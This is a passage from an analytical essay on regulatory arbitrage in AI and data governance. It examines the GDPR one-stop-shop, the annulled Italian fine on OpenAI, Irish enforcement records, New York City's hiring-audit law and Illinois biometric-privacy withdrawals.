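With these figures, the deployer complies wherever *p* is above 0.08, because 8% of $5 million is $400,000. If the lax state raised its *p* from 0.01 to 0.1, the deployer would comply in both states and gain nothing by moving, even though the strict state would still be twice as likely to catch a violation. Uneven enforcement therefore gives a deployer a reason to move only if at least one authority enforces too weakly to make compliance worthwhile.

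The gain also can't exceed the cost of complying. A state with no enforcement would save this deployer $400,000 a year. Few relocations would pay for themselves by avoiding a duty that costs a few thousand dollars, such as sending applicants a notice. *Red Teaming AI Policy* cites estimates that making some AI systems comply with the AI Act could cost as much as €400,000, but most of the Act's obligations fall on providers.

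The example so far assumes that moving takes the deployer out of the strict state's reach, but it would not if that state's law protected its residents wherever the deployer has its offices. After the move, the deployer would still face a 0.2 chance of a $5 million sanction over the residents it scores, so it would still do best to comply for $400,000. It would gain nothing from moving and would lose the cost of the move. It could escape the law only by withdrawing, which means no longer serving the strict state's residents. Withdrawing would make financial sense if the deployer earned less than $400,000 a year from those residents before compliance costs.

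Distance could restore some of the gain, because an authority may struggle to inspect a company in another state or to collect a fine from one with no local assets. If the move reduced the strict state's *p* from 0.2 to below 0.08, the deployer would save money by breaking the law.

### What the calculation leaves out

Deployers rarely know *p*, their chance of being caught. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) treats imperfect knowledge of the odds and size of sanctions as an extension of the basic theory. A company that overestimates *p* may comply even in a lax state, and one that could not survive a $5 million penalty may comply even if it estimates *p* correctly.

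Private lawsuits can raise the cost of a breach where the authority does not enforce the rules. In the lax state, a 10% yearly chance of losing a $5 million case would add $500,000 to the expected yearly cost of a breach, which alone would make compliance cheaper.

Customers may insist on compliance too. A staffing agency that moves to a lax state will still need a bias audit if its largest clients demand one before they accept its candidates.

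Reputation matters most when the public can see what a company is doing. A robotaxi company's choice of city, for example, is much more visible than an employer's choice of where to base its recruiting software. Pollman argues that a business can lose its "social license", the approval of the people its activities affect, if it pursues arbitrage aggressively. Her main case is Uber in London, where the transport authority refused to renew its licence in 2017. Uber won a shorter licence than normal on appeal in 2018, after agreeing to changes that included new local leadership and an independent board to oversee its British operations. The authority's reasons included Uber's failings on public safety and its use of software to deceive enforcement officials elsewhere, so the case is weak evidence of how much lawful arbitrage alone harms a company.

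Market size and local resources also keep companies from moving. When Amazon held a nationwide contest for a second headquarters, many cities offered lucrative deals, but it chose the New York and Washington areas, two of the most expensive in the country. It later dropped New York after a public outcry. Pollman explains such choices by "bundling", which means that a company gets a location's whole body of law, workers and customers together and cannot pick only one lenient rule. Amazon had even less choice about where to put its warehouses, because it needed them near major cities to make deliveries.

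### The four legal ties

Four kinds of fact can tie a deployer to an authority, and the deployer must change something different to escape each one.

| Legal tie | Example | What the deployer must change to escape | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | The GDPR's lead authority | The country of its main EU establishment | The old location's staff and other advantages, but not its customers |
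| Affected people | Colorado's AI law | Whom it hires, lends to or serves | The business it does with those people |
| Place of operation | State rules for self-driving cars | Where its vehicles, clinics or other facilities operate | Customers who need the service in that place |
| Product category | Medical device rules | What the product does, or what its maker claims it does | Some functions or marketing claims |

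The second premise is most plausible for headquarters, because a company can move its main establishment and keep its customers. It is partly true of product categories, but the provider usually designs and describes the product, and a deployer may only be able to choose between products. Where the tie is the affected people or the place of operation, a company normally has to give up the business an authority oversees to escape that authority, though it can still choose which market to enter first.

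Lancieri and colleagues expect evading a country's rules to cost a company most when it depends on large, indivisible assets there, because the state can seize them, and least when it can supply its product over the internet.

A law can use more than one tie. The AI Act covers deployers established in the EU, and deployers elsewhere if people in the EU use the system's output. An American recruitment agency that sends AI-generated scores to an employer in Paris would fall under it. *Red Teaming AI Policy* identifies a possible gap if a recruiter in America reads the scores and sends the employer only her own decision. The agency could argue that nobody in the EU uses the AI's output. The Act's preamble says that the law should apply to output intended for use in the EU. This weakens the agency's argument but may not defeat it, because the agency could still say that a person produced the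 decision.

Moving computers elsewhere is less likely to avoid a law that protects local people. Google argued that the Illinois law on biometric data, such as face scans, did not apply to it because the relevant conduct took place on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case, emphasizing that Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them through an Illinois internet address.

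Governments can also change a legal tie once companies start to exploit it. After a US court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe, Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018. American companies must now hand over data under a warrant or subpoena wherever they store it, so they can no longer avoid such an order by moving a server abroad.

Laws with this kind of reach remain the exception, according to Lancieri and colleagues, and enforcing them abroad can be expensive. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of AI governance, emphasises that a domestic regulator has direct authority only over deployers inside its territory, and that domestic rules bind foreign providers only when they sell into the territory or operate there. A state can write a law that protects its residents from a distant deployer, but it may need help enforcing it from the deployer's home authorities,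 which may be more lenient.

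## Rules tied to a company's European headquarters: the GDPR

The GDPR regulates companies that operate across borders according to the location of their European headquarters, which should be the easiest legal tie to exploit. Critics have long accused US technology companies of settling in Ireland because its data protection authority is lenient. In March 2026 an Italian court gave these critics a new argument when it annulled a fine on OpenAI because the company had acquired an Irish establishment while the case was still open.

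### How the one-stop-shop works

The one-stop-shop covers only cross-border processing, where a company uses personal data through offices in several EU countries, or through one office in a way that substantially affects people in several. A hospital in Turin that uses software to rank its own patients deals only with the Italian authority, and would still do so if it changed its company structure.

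For a company that operates across borders, the lead authority depends on its main establishment, normally the place of its central administration in the EU. If another EU office decides why and how the company uses personal data, and has the power to carry out those decisions, that office is the main establishment instead. As PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* explains, an establishment needs real activity and stable arrangements, so registering a subsidiary is not enough.

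Suppose a hiring platform has its main establishment in Dublin, and an applicant in Milan complains that its software rejected her unlawfully. The case would normally go through these steps:

1. The Italian authority receives the complaint and passes it to the Irish authority, which leads.
2. The Irish authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the authorities of all the countries concerned.
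3. Those authorities have four weeks to object, and must give reasons. If none objects, the draft binds them all.
4. If the Irish authority accepts an objection, it revises the draft and the others have two weeks to respond.
5. If it rejects an objection, the European Data Protection Board settles the dispute with a binding decision. This takes a two-thirds majority of the national authorities, or a simple majority if they miss the first deadline.
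6. The Irish authority issues the final decision, which has to follow the Board's ruling.

Other authorities can therefore correct a lenient draft. When the Irish authority proposed a fine for WhatsApp over its privacy information, several of them objected, and the Board required a significantly higher fine. The Irish authority fined WhatsApp €225 million in August 2021. Delay is harder to correct, because the other authorities have nothing to object to until the lead authority produces a draft. The GDPR sets no deadline for the investigation before the draft, and the EU has since tried to fix this with a new procedural regulation.

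Another authority can act without the lead authority in a few situations. It can handle a case that concerns only an establishment in its own country, or that substantially affects people only there, unless the lead authority takes it over. For example, if a Dublin-based group's Spanish subsidiary uses software to screen applicants for jobs in Spain, the Spanish authority may well keep the case. Any authority can also order urgent measures on its own territory for up to three months and ask the Board for a faster ruling. Another authority can also act if the lead authority declines the case.

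A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, so any of the thirty countries' authorities can investigate it. It must usually appoint a representative in the EU, but that doesn't give it access to the one-stop-shop. In July 2026 the Italian authority fined the US company behind Character.AI, a service for chatting with virtual characters, €158,000. One of its failings was appointing its EU representative late, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*. Such a company has a good reason to open a European office even if every authority is equally strict, because it would then deal with one authority instead of thirty.

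### Italy, Ireland and ChatGPT

OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 20 March 2023 a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, opened an investigation on its own initiative after press reports of the fault (*Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755*, 2024). On 30 March it ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI suspended ChatGPT there.

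The order got quick results. On 11 April the Garante agreed to lift it on conditions, including an information campaign in the Italian media. The service returned on 28 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine*. By then OpenAI had made its privacy policy more visible and created a form that let people in the EU opt out of having their data used for training, according to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*. It also introduced an age check.

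OpenAI had incorporated an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the fault and six days before the Italian order, but this did not immediately change which regulator was in charge. On 26 January 2024 the Garante formally notified OpenAI of the violations it alleged. On 15 February Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment and became the lead authority.

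The Garante then split the case, sending Ireland the files on infringements it considered ongoing and keeping those on infringements it considered finished. On 2 November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online. It found that OpenAI had not reported the March 2023 fault to the Garante, had started training its models on personal data without first identifying a legal basis, had given people inadequate information and had no system for checking users' ages. It also found that OpenAI had not run the campaign ordered in 2023.

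OpenAI challenged the decision in the Court of Rome on ten grounds. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provided a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 it annulled the whole decision on the first ground alone, that the Garante had no competence to make it (Tribunale Ordinario di Roma, 2026). The court did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR.

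The GDPR has no rule for what happens when a company acquires a main establishment in the middle of a case. The court therefore relied on a 2019 opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which it treated as authoritative guidance although the opinion is not binding law. Under that opinion, competence can change until an authority adopts a final decision, so a pending case moves to the new lead authority. The Garante had been entitled to open its case in January 2024, but the case was still pending when the Irish authority took the lead in February. In the court's view, the Garante should then have handed over everything.

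The Garante argued that the one-stop-shop could not apply to infringements that ended before OpenAI had an Irish establishment, and cited a passage on continuing infringements in the Board's opinion. The court replied that the passage doesn't exclude finished infringements, because the Board wrote that the question arises "mainly" with continuing ones. The court also objected to making competence depend on whether an infringement was continuing. A judge would have to examine the substance of a case to find out which authority could decide it, and one company could face several authorities over the same events, as OpenAI had. The court added that other authorities with open cases against OpenAI had sent their files to Ireland.

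### Conduct that may fall to no authority

Christakis and Monga argue in *Establish, Then Escape* (2026) that the ruling may have left some of OpenAI's conduct without any authority to judge it. They reason that a lead authority's competence comes from the company's establishment in its country, so it is doubtful that Ireland can punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had an establishment there. The clearest example is OpenAI's failure to report the fault of March 2023 within 72 hours, a deadline that passed before the Irish subsidiary was incorporated. If the Garante has lost its competence and Ireland never had any, no authority can sanction that failure.

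The law firm ADVANT Nctm is less worried, and presumes in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) that the Irish authority will deal with the alleged infringements. The Board's opinion offers some support for this. It says that the transferred case continues under the new lead authority, and transferring a case that nobody could decide would make little sense. But the Court of Rome never explained how the Irish authority could have jurisdiction over conduct that had already ended, and OpenAI could contest that in the Irish courts. Christakis and Monga think the EU's Court of Justice may need to answer the question.

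The Garante could appeal to Italy's supreme court, but no public report appears to show that it had done so by early December 2026. The Irish authority does not appear to have published a decision on ChatGPT's launch either. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), written just after the ruling, the Italian fine was the only final decision any European authority had adopted covering that period.

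The ruling could also benefit DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Because it has no EU establishment, about a dozen authorities are investigating it in parallel, and Italy has banned its service. Christakis and Monga ask what would happen if DeepSeek opened an office in one EU country and obtained recognition a month before an authority elsewhere fined it. Under the Court of Rome's reasoning, that fine would be invalid, and every other authority would have to give up its pending case. Christakis and Monga doubt that the chosen country could then punish conduct that had ended elsewhere before the office opened.

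Opening a European office would expose DeepSeek to enforcement, because a real establishment has staff, contracts and assets that a European authority can reach. Doing so to escape pending cases therefore makes most sense for a company that wants to stay in Europe anyway. Authorities can also respond by deciding faster, since the ruling protects only a company that obtains recognition before the final decision. The ruling also came from a single judge at first instance and does not bind courts in other countries.

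The case is good evidence that a company can change its regulator, even halfway through an investigation, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI set out to do so. The Italian order can't have prompted OpenAI to incorporate in Ireland, because OpenAI had already done so six days earlier, and plans for a European subsidiary probably predated the fault. The request for recognition could have been a response to the Italian case, but the court made no finding on intent (PPC Land, 2026). OpenAI runs ChatGPT as well as building the models behind it, but an employer that only buys access to a chatbot can't move its own case to Ireland by pointing to OpenAI's office there.

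### Did companies choose Ireland for its regulator?

*Europe's enforcement paralysis* (Ryan and Toner, 2021), a report for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, listed the lead authorities of 33 prominent technology organisations. Ireland's authority was the lead for fifteen, including Apple, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and TikTok. The Dutch authority was the lead for six, including Netflix and Uber, and Luxembourg's for Amazon and PayPal. The lead authorities for the other ten were spread over five countries, including France for IBM and Germany for Palantir.

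Tax could explain much of this pattern. Ireland, the Netherlands and Luxembourg have all attracted multinationals with favourable tax rules, and together they had 23 of the 33. But lenient enforcement could also explain much of it, because the Dutch and Irish authorities both have low fining rates in noyb's figures.

The older companies more likely chose Ireland for tax and other business reasons than for the one-stop-shop, which took effect in 2018. Apple opened its factory in Cork in 1980, and Google and Facebook chose Dublin years before 2018. Regulation could still have been a motive. Under the EU's earlier data protection law, a company could already argue that it was subject only to the law of the country where it was established, and Ryan and Toner describe the Irish authority as chronically underfunded for two decades.

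The amounts at stake also suggest that tax is a stronger reason than lenient enforcement to choose Ireland. Ireland taxed trading profits at 12.5% for many years, half of France's current rate of 25%. At those rates, a hypothetical company with €10 billion of taxable profit would save €1.25 billion a year by booking it in Ireland rather than France. The Irish authority's fines have averaged about €530 million a year across all companies since the GDPR took effect. A large, profitable company would therefore have reason to choose Ireland even if its authority were fairly strict. The comparison leaves out orders to stop using data, which could cost an advertising company more than any fine, and real tax bills depend on much more than the headline rate.

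Language and existing offices also matter. Ireland is the largest English-speaking country left in the EU, and thousands of people in Dublin have already worked for an American technology company. These advantages would apply to OpenAI, which had little immediate tax to save because it was making losses when it incorporated there. But it may have been planning for future profits, or have wanted the regulator its competitors already knew.

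PPC Land writes that Ireland's position "was not accidental; it was the product of deliberate corporate structuring". That is plausible, but the structuring could have been for tax, and the article cites no study that separates the motives. Several kinds of evidence could:

- **Records of the decision.** Board papers or advice from the time would show whether a company compared regulators at all.
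- **Companies that split their functions.** A group that pays its taxes in one country but places its decisions about data in another has revealed something about how it sees the second country's authority.
- **Changes in tax.** Ireland raised the rate for the largest groups to 15% in 2024, which cut its advantage over France from 12.5 percentage points to 10. If tax is the main attraction, fewer large groups should choose Ireland as the gap narrows.
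- **Changes in enforcement.** Irish fines grew sharply from 2021. If companies came for leniency, new ones should have begun to choose other countries, and some of those already there should have left.

The last test is the most informative, although nobody seems to have carried it out systematically. OpenAI chose Ireland after the WhatsApp fine, which suggests that large fines did not deter it. No prominent company appears to have moved its main establishment after a large penalty. Going to court is cheaper than leaving for a company with thousands of local staff. TikTok appealed against its €530 million Irish fine. Amazon challenged the €746 million fine that Luxembourg's authority imposed on it in 2021, and a court there annulled the fine in March 2026 because the authority had not properly assessed whether Amazon was at fault.

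Facebook responded to the GDPR in 2018 by transferring users who were outside the EU to its US headquarters, but it did not look for a more lenient authority within the EU.

### The dispute over the Irish authority

People who use these companies' services depend on how Ireland's data protection authority performs, whatever brought the companies there. Ryan and Toner found that the authority was leading 164 cross-border cases in May 2021 but had sent only 4 draft decisions to its counterparts in its first three years as a lead authority. Spain's authority had produced 41 with a smaller budget, €15.8 million against Ireland's €19.1 million. In July 2021 a committee of the Irish parliament urged the Irish authority to "move from emphasising guidance to emphasising enforcement".

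These figures exaggerate the difference somewhat. A draft about a small retailer's failure to delete an address counts as much as one about Facebook's entire business model, and the count leaves out complaints that the authority settled by agreement. But the largest companies were in Ireland, so the shortage of Irish decisions left Europe's most widely used services largely unjudged for three years.

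Ireland's Data Protection Commission has since looked less lenient. It has imposed €4.04 billion in fines since May 2018, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). PPC Land puts the total for all European authorities at about €7.1 billion, so Ireland accounts for more than half. The commission's budget reached €29.12 million in 2025, and it had 295 staff by the end of the year, well above the 175 in the older staffing comparison.

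Other authorities also seem to object less to Irish drafts than they did over WhatsApp. The 2025 TikTok decision went ahead with their agreement. The EDPB's summary of its work in 2025 lists 29 opinions but no binding decision in a dispute between authorities (EDPB, 2026). This suggests that Irish drafts now come closer to what other authorities want, though some authorities might have stopped spending time on objections. The lack of disputes is also no evidence about cases that have not yet reached a draft.

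noyb's main criticism is that companies have paid very little of this money. In 2025 it put the share collected at 0.6% of the fines that Ireland had issued against large technology companies. That figure is less damning than it sounds, because Irish courts must confirm a fine before the state can collect it, and companies appeal against the biggest ones. Meta's €1.2 billion fine for transferring data to the United States, the largest under the GDPR, is among those still before the courts. The authority can't be blamed for an appeal. A company deciding whether to comply will nevertheless take into account that it may not have to pay for years.

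Delay reduces a penalty even when the company eventually pays in full. On 21 September 2026 the Irish authority fined Google €403 million over its use of location data and gave it six months to comply (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ireland's data watchdog has fined Google €403M over location data*). European consumer groups had brought the complaints, some as early as 2018 (The Irish Times, 2026, *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs*). At 5% interest, about €273 million set aside in 2018 would have grown to €403 million by 2026. Google could also keep earning money from the data during those eight years.

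Critics also question the authority's independence. In January 2025 the EU's General Court ruled against it for refusing to investigate Meta's handling of sensitive data, which was the subject of a complaint filed the day the GDPR took effect. Later that year Niamh Sweeney, who had spent nearly eight years at Meta, became one of the authority's three commissioners. noyb called her a "US big tech lobbyist". Her career is a fair reason to watch how the authority treats Meta, but it isn't evidence of how she will decide cases.

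In 2025, data protection authorities across the EU registered 414 new cross-border cases and started 1,299 one-stop-shop procedures, of which 572 led to final decisions. Ireland concluded 208 cross-border complaints, up from 145 in 2024, and reported 163 amicable settlements through the cooperation procedure. The Irish and European figures count different things, so they can't be used to calculate Ireland's share of the work.

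Ireland also reported 10 final decisions in 2025 and concluded 4 large-scale inquiries. It still had 87 inquiries open at the end of the year, 53 of them cross-border, according to Maples Group's *Spotlight on the Irish Data Protection Commission's Annual Report*. New cases of all kinds rose 45% to 16,160, while the authority concluded 11,734. It said the increase had affected its response times. On this evidence, a company under Irish supervision has a real chance of receiving a very large fine, though the process will probably be slow.

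### AI training and chatbots

The Irish authority has mostly tried to persuade AI companies before they launch a product, and has sometimes threatened or taken legal action. In June 2024, after intensive discussions with the authority, Meta agreed to pause its plan to train language models on what adults in Europe had posted publicly on Facebook and Instagram. The authority then asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion on AI models, which the Board adopted that December. By the time Meta started training in May 2025, it had improved its notices to users, made it easier to object and added technical safeguards, such as removing identifying details from the data. Cross-Border Data Forum says the new conditions "bore little resemblance" to Meta's original proposal.

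The authority was more forceful with X, the social network whose users' posts were used to train the chatbot Grok. In August 2024 it applied urgently to the Irish High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts. Cross-Border Data Forum describes this as the first time a lead authority had used such powers over AI. The court case ended in September, when X agreed to suspend the processing permanently. The authority still opened a formal inquiry the following spring into X's use of European users' data to train AI.

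The Data Protection Commission does much of its other work on AI in private. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), which it published, describes a "quasi-regulatory sandbox" in which companies voluntarily discuss products with its staff before they process any personal data. The aim is to find serious risks early and change the design. The commission says this has significantly improved compliance, and it expects more cases about AI agents (Woollacott, 2026, *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*). The claim about compliance is the commission's assessment of its own programme. Outsiders have little means of telling whether the arrangement prevents harm that a fine would only punish years later or lets companies negotiate milder terms than a formal decision would impose.

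Italy acted faster and more publicly than Ireland. It restricted ChatGPT ten days after the fault, while Ireland has not published a decision on the launch more than two and a half years after becoming the lead authority. But an Italian order directly protects only people in Italy, and OpenAI made changes for other Europeans voluntarily. Meta's pause covered users in all thirty countries because Ireland was Meta's lead authority. Everyone in those countries benefits from a strict lead authority, but when it is lenient, other authorities can do little more than take temporary measures until it produces a draft decision.

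A recent example concerns AI agents, which can read a user's email and private messages to act on them. Several companies had planned to train their models on data from those messages, according to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), issued on 4 December. The authority told them that this would break the GDPR, and they committed not to do it. The commitment also matters to people who have never used an agent but have written to someone who does. It won't appear in statistics on fines or decisions, and because the statement doesn't name the companies, neither their users nor most researchers can check whether they keep it.

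## Rules tied to the people affected: US state and city AI laws

OpenAI changed its European regulator by setting up a subsidiary in Dublin. An employer that uses software to score job applicants in Illinois can't avoid that state's law by moving its head office to Dallas, because the law protects people who apply for work in Illinois. The employer can still avoid much of the cost of complying by ignoring the law, deciding that it doesn't apply, or no longer using the software in that state.

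### Why moving the head office does not help

A state can sue an out-of-state company over how it treats the state's residents. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender based outside the state. She alleged it had failed to test its AI underwriting for unfair effects on Black and Hispanic applicants, among others. Massachusetts had no general AI law, so she relied on consumer protection and fair lending law.

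Being based in another state also protects a company less than being based in another country. Courts in one state must generally honour a money judgment from another, so a company that loses a damages case in Illinois can't avoid paying by keeping its assets in Texas. Enforcement is less certain for civil fines because of an old exception for penal judgments.

A company may still be subject to a state's law after giving up its customers there. Clearview AI, the facial recognition company that several European authorities penalised, is based in New York. After Illinois residents sued it in 2020 under the state's biometric privacy law, it said it would close the accounts of its Illinois customers. The litigation continued because the law protects the people whose faces a company scans, regardless of who its customers are. In a 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU),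 Clearview agreed to stop selling access to its face database to most private companies nationwide.

New York City's law on hiring software, Local Law 144, is easier to avoid because it depends partly on where the job is. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), it applies if the job is at an office in the city at least part of the time, or is fully remote but associated with an office there. It also covers employment agencies located in the city. When the law applies, the employer has to notify only applicants who live in the city. The law does not protect a Brooklyn resident who applies directly to an employer for an office job in Newark, New Jersey.

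An employer with offices in both cities could therefore remove its remote jobs from the law's coverage by attaching them to Newark instead of Manhattan, without anyone moving. If the change were genuine, this would be regulatory arbitrage, and much cheaper than moving a headquarters. There appear to be no documented cases, but an applicant would be unlikely to notice one.

### What Local Law 144 requires

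The city council passed the law in 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023. An employer may not use an automated tool to help choose whom to hire or promote unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The vendor can arrange the audit, but the employer is still responsible for making sure it took place.

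The audit compares how often the tool favours people of different sexes and ethnic groups. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give a simple example. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The women's "impact ratio" is their rate divided by that of the most selected group:

0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8

US agencies that enforce employment discrimination law use the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no such threshold. An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.5 meets its duty under this law by publishing the figure, though it may still be breaking federal, state or city discrimination law.

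Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues (2024) point out in *Null Compliance* that the law doesn't specify whether a violation is one tool, one applicant or one job advert. Counting one violation a day, they calculate a maximum of $547,500 a year. If an audit cost an employer $20,000 a year (a hypothetical figure), complying would be cheaper on average if the chance of paying that maximum was above about 3.7%. At the lowest daily penalty, the chance would have to be above about 11%.

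Publishing an audit can cost an employer far more than the audit itself, because a bad result gives federal regulators and rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination case. Employers whose tools look most biased therefore have the most to lose from complying, and applicants most need to know about those tools.

### Deciding that the law does not apply

Employers can lawfully stay outside Local Law 144 and keep using their software, because the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

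Suppose two banks in Manhattan buy the same tool for scoring job applicants. One tells its recruiters to treat the score as the most important factor, while the other tells them to weigh it equally with work experience. Only the first bank needs an audit, even if recruiters at both follow the score in practice. The second bank has changed its legal position with a sentence in an internal policy that outsiders can't see, which is similar to relabelling a product.

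Wright and colleagues tested how much an applicant could find out. They started from employers that had hired recent Cornell University graduates, added large internship providers and companies already known to have published audits, and drew a random sample of 391. In October and November 2023, 155 trained students searched the employers' websites and job adverts, spending up to thirty minutes on each. The researchers checked what the students found and emailed employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

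| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a job open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without a job open there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had both an audit and a notice that met the researchers' understanding of the law. The other 380 did not necessarily break it. Some may have used no such software, and others may have decided that their tools fell outside the definition. Some may also have emailed their notices after people applied, which the students could not see because they did not submit applications. Outsiders do not know which employers the law covers, so they cannot tell whether a missing audit or notice is a breach. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

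The employers' replies show how much the law's reach depends on the definition. Of the 26 that responded, 23 wrote that the law did not apply to them. One employer published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law didn't cover its tool.

The audits that employers did publish were suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had removed an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the students began searching. It may have stopped using the tool in New York, but selective publication would also leave few low ratios on display, and an employer that withholds the audit of a tool it still uses is breaking the law.

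The sample leans towards employers of graduates and covers only the law's first months. Gerchick and five colleagues from the ACLU and several universities searched for longer, spending hundreds of hours looking for every public audit between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit, while more than 98% used software to track applicants, according to an industry report. Much of that software may only store applications, so the gap overstates the number of missing audits. Even so, it seems unlikely that only about 2% of these companies let software weigh heavily in hiring for New York jobs.

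Published audits also often left out people whose sex or ethnicity the employer did not know. Suppose that, in the example of the 200 applicants, another 50 applicants left the question about sex blank and 10 of them advanced. If all 50 were women, the women's true selection rate would be 50 out of 150, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to about 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often push a tool's impact ratio below the four-fifths threshold. They judge the audits inadequate as evaluations of bias, so applicants would learn less from them than they might expect even if every employer fully complied with the law.

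### How the city enforced it

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints to find breaches. It received only two about hiring tools in the two years to June 2025, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026). An audit published by the New York State Comptroller in December 2025 helps explain why. The Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline posing as people with complaints about hiring software. 75% of these test calls never reached the department, DLA Piper reports. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

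The department had also reviewed 32 companies on its own initiative and found one problem. When the Comptroller's staff examined the same companies, they identified at least 17 potential breaches, involving audit quality, auditor independence, the data and methods auditors used, and where employers posted the results. Queens Ledger's *CM Won Introduces AI Oversight Bill* describes problems in more than half of the 32 audits, while DLA Piper counts 17 issues, and one company could have several. The breaches are potential because the Comptroller can't rule on whether an employer broke the law.

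The department took its 32 companies from lists that Cornell researchers and the ACLU had compiled of employers with published audits. All of them had therefore done at least part of what the law required, and an employer that used a biased tool and posted nothing would not have been included. To find such employers, the Comptroller's staff searched federal discrimination cases and complaints for companies that might be using or selling these tools, but the department did not routinely follow such leads.

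The causes of this weak enforcement are easier to separate than in most of the European examples. One was limited capacity. Commissioner Mayuga told the council in 2025 that the department lacked expertise and new funding, and that she would continue an "education-first approach". Yet the department rarely asked for help from staff in the city's technology office who could have provided it. It was also willing to enforce other laws, so employers could face a department that was strict about shift changes but passive about hiring software. In 2025 it won $38.9 million from Starbucks for breaking the city's law on work schedules, as Levine (2026) recounts in *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*.

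Sources disagree about whether the department had to wait for complaints. Wright and colleagues read the law as giving it no power to investigate proactively. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller concluded in an audit that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department seldom used it. If the Comptroller is right, the department chose to rely on complaints.

A second authority, the Comptroller, uncovered this, which supports the argument that overlapping oversight catches what one office misses. But the Comptroller audits agencies and cannot fine employers under Local Law 144.

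### What the city has done since the audit

The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. According to Timko and Schmidt, its commitments include clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, use of the city's technology experts and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to research why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding breaches without complaints, or to investigate fully the potential breaches the Comptroller had found. It cited limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But it had little way to tell, because it had received only two complaints in two years and its list was made up of companies that had published audits.

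Mayor Zohran Mamdani took office in January 2026 and appointed Samuel Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, to run the department. Its budget and authorised staff have grown since then, but hiring has lagged. In March it had 425 employees and was authorised to have 484. By May, according to Levine's budget testimony that month, the authorised number had risen to 561, but the number of employees had fallen to 409.

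The new leadership first focused on hidden fees, subscriptions and delivery workers' pay. Levine's two budget testimonies do not mention Local Law 144, and neither does *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026), the law firm Gibson Dunn's review of the department's priorities in April.

By the autumn AI had become a higher priority. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported in October that Levine had set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), written in November, lists algorithmic decisions among the department's early areas of focus and describes a new research and analytics division. It advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. Law firms gain clients by warning of strict enforcement, so the advice is better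 evidence of what employers are hearing than of what the department will do.

The New York City Council has taken smaller steps. Its *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools and hiring software affect employees. A bill that Council Member Julie Won introduced in May would create an AI oversight office inside the department, which could take complaints and recommend enforcement but could not impose penalties itself.

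### Withdrawing a product or switching off a tool

Some companies respond to a strict state law by not offering the product it covers in that state. Most documented cases come from Illinois, whose Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to give written notice and get consent before it collects a face scan or fingerprint. People can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted recklessly or intentionally, without proving any further harm. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a suit under the act over its photo-tagging feature.

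Sony does not sell its robot dog, Aibo, in Illinois. The dog uses a camera to recognise familiar people, and Sony cites the state's biometric law as the reason on its support pages. Consent from the owner would not cover visitors, whose faces the camera also captures.

Meta's withdrawal was broader and shorter, starting in May 2022 when it switched off many face filters and avatars on its apps in Illinois and Texas. It denied that the technology was facial recognition, and said it was acting "to prevent meritless and distracting litigation". It later brought effects back for users who opted in.

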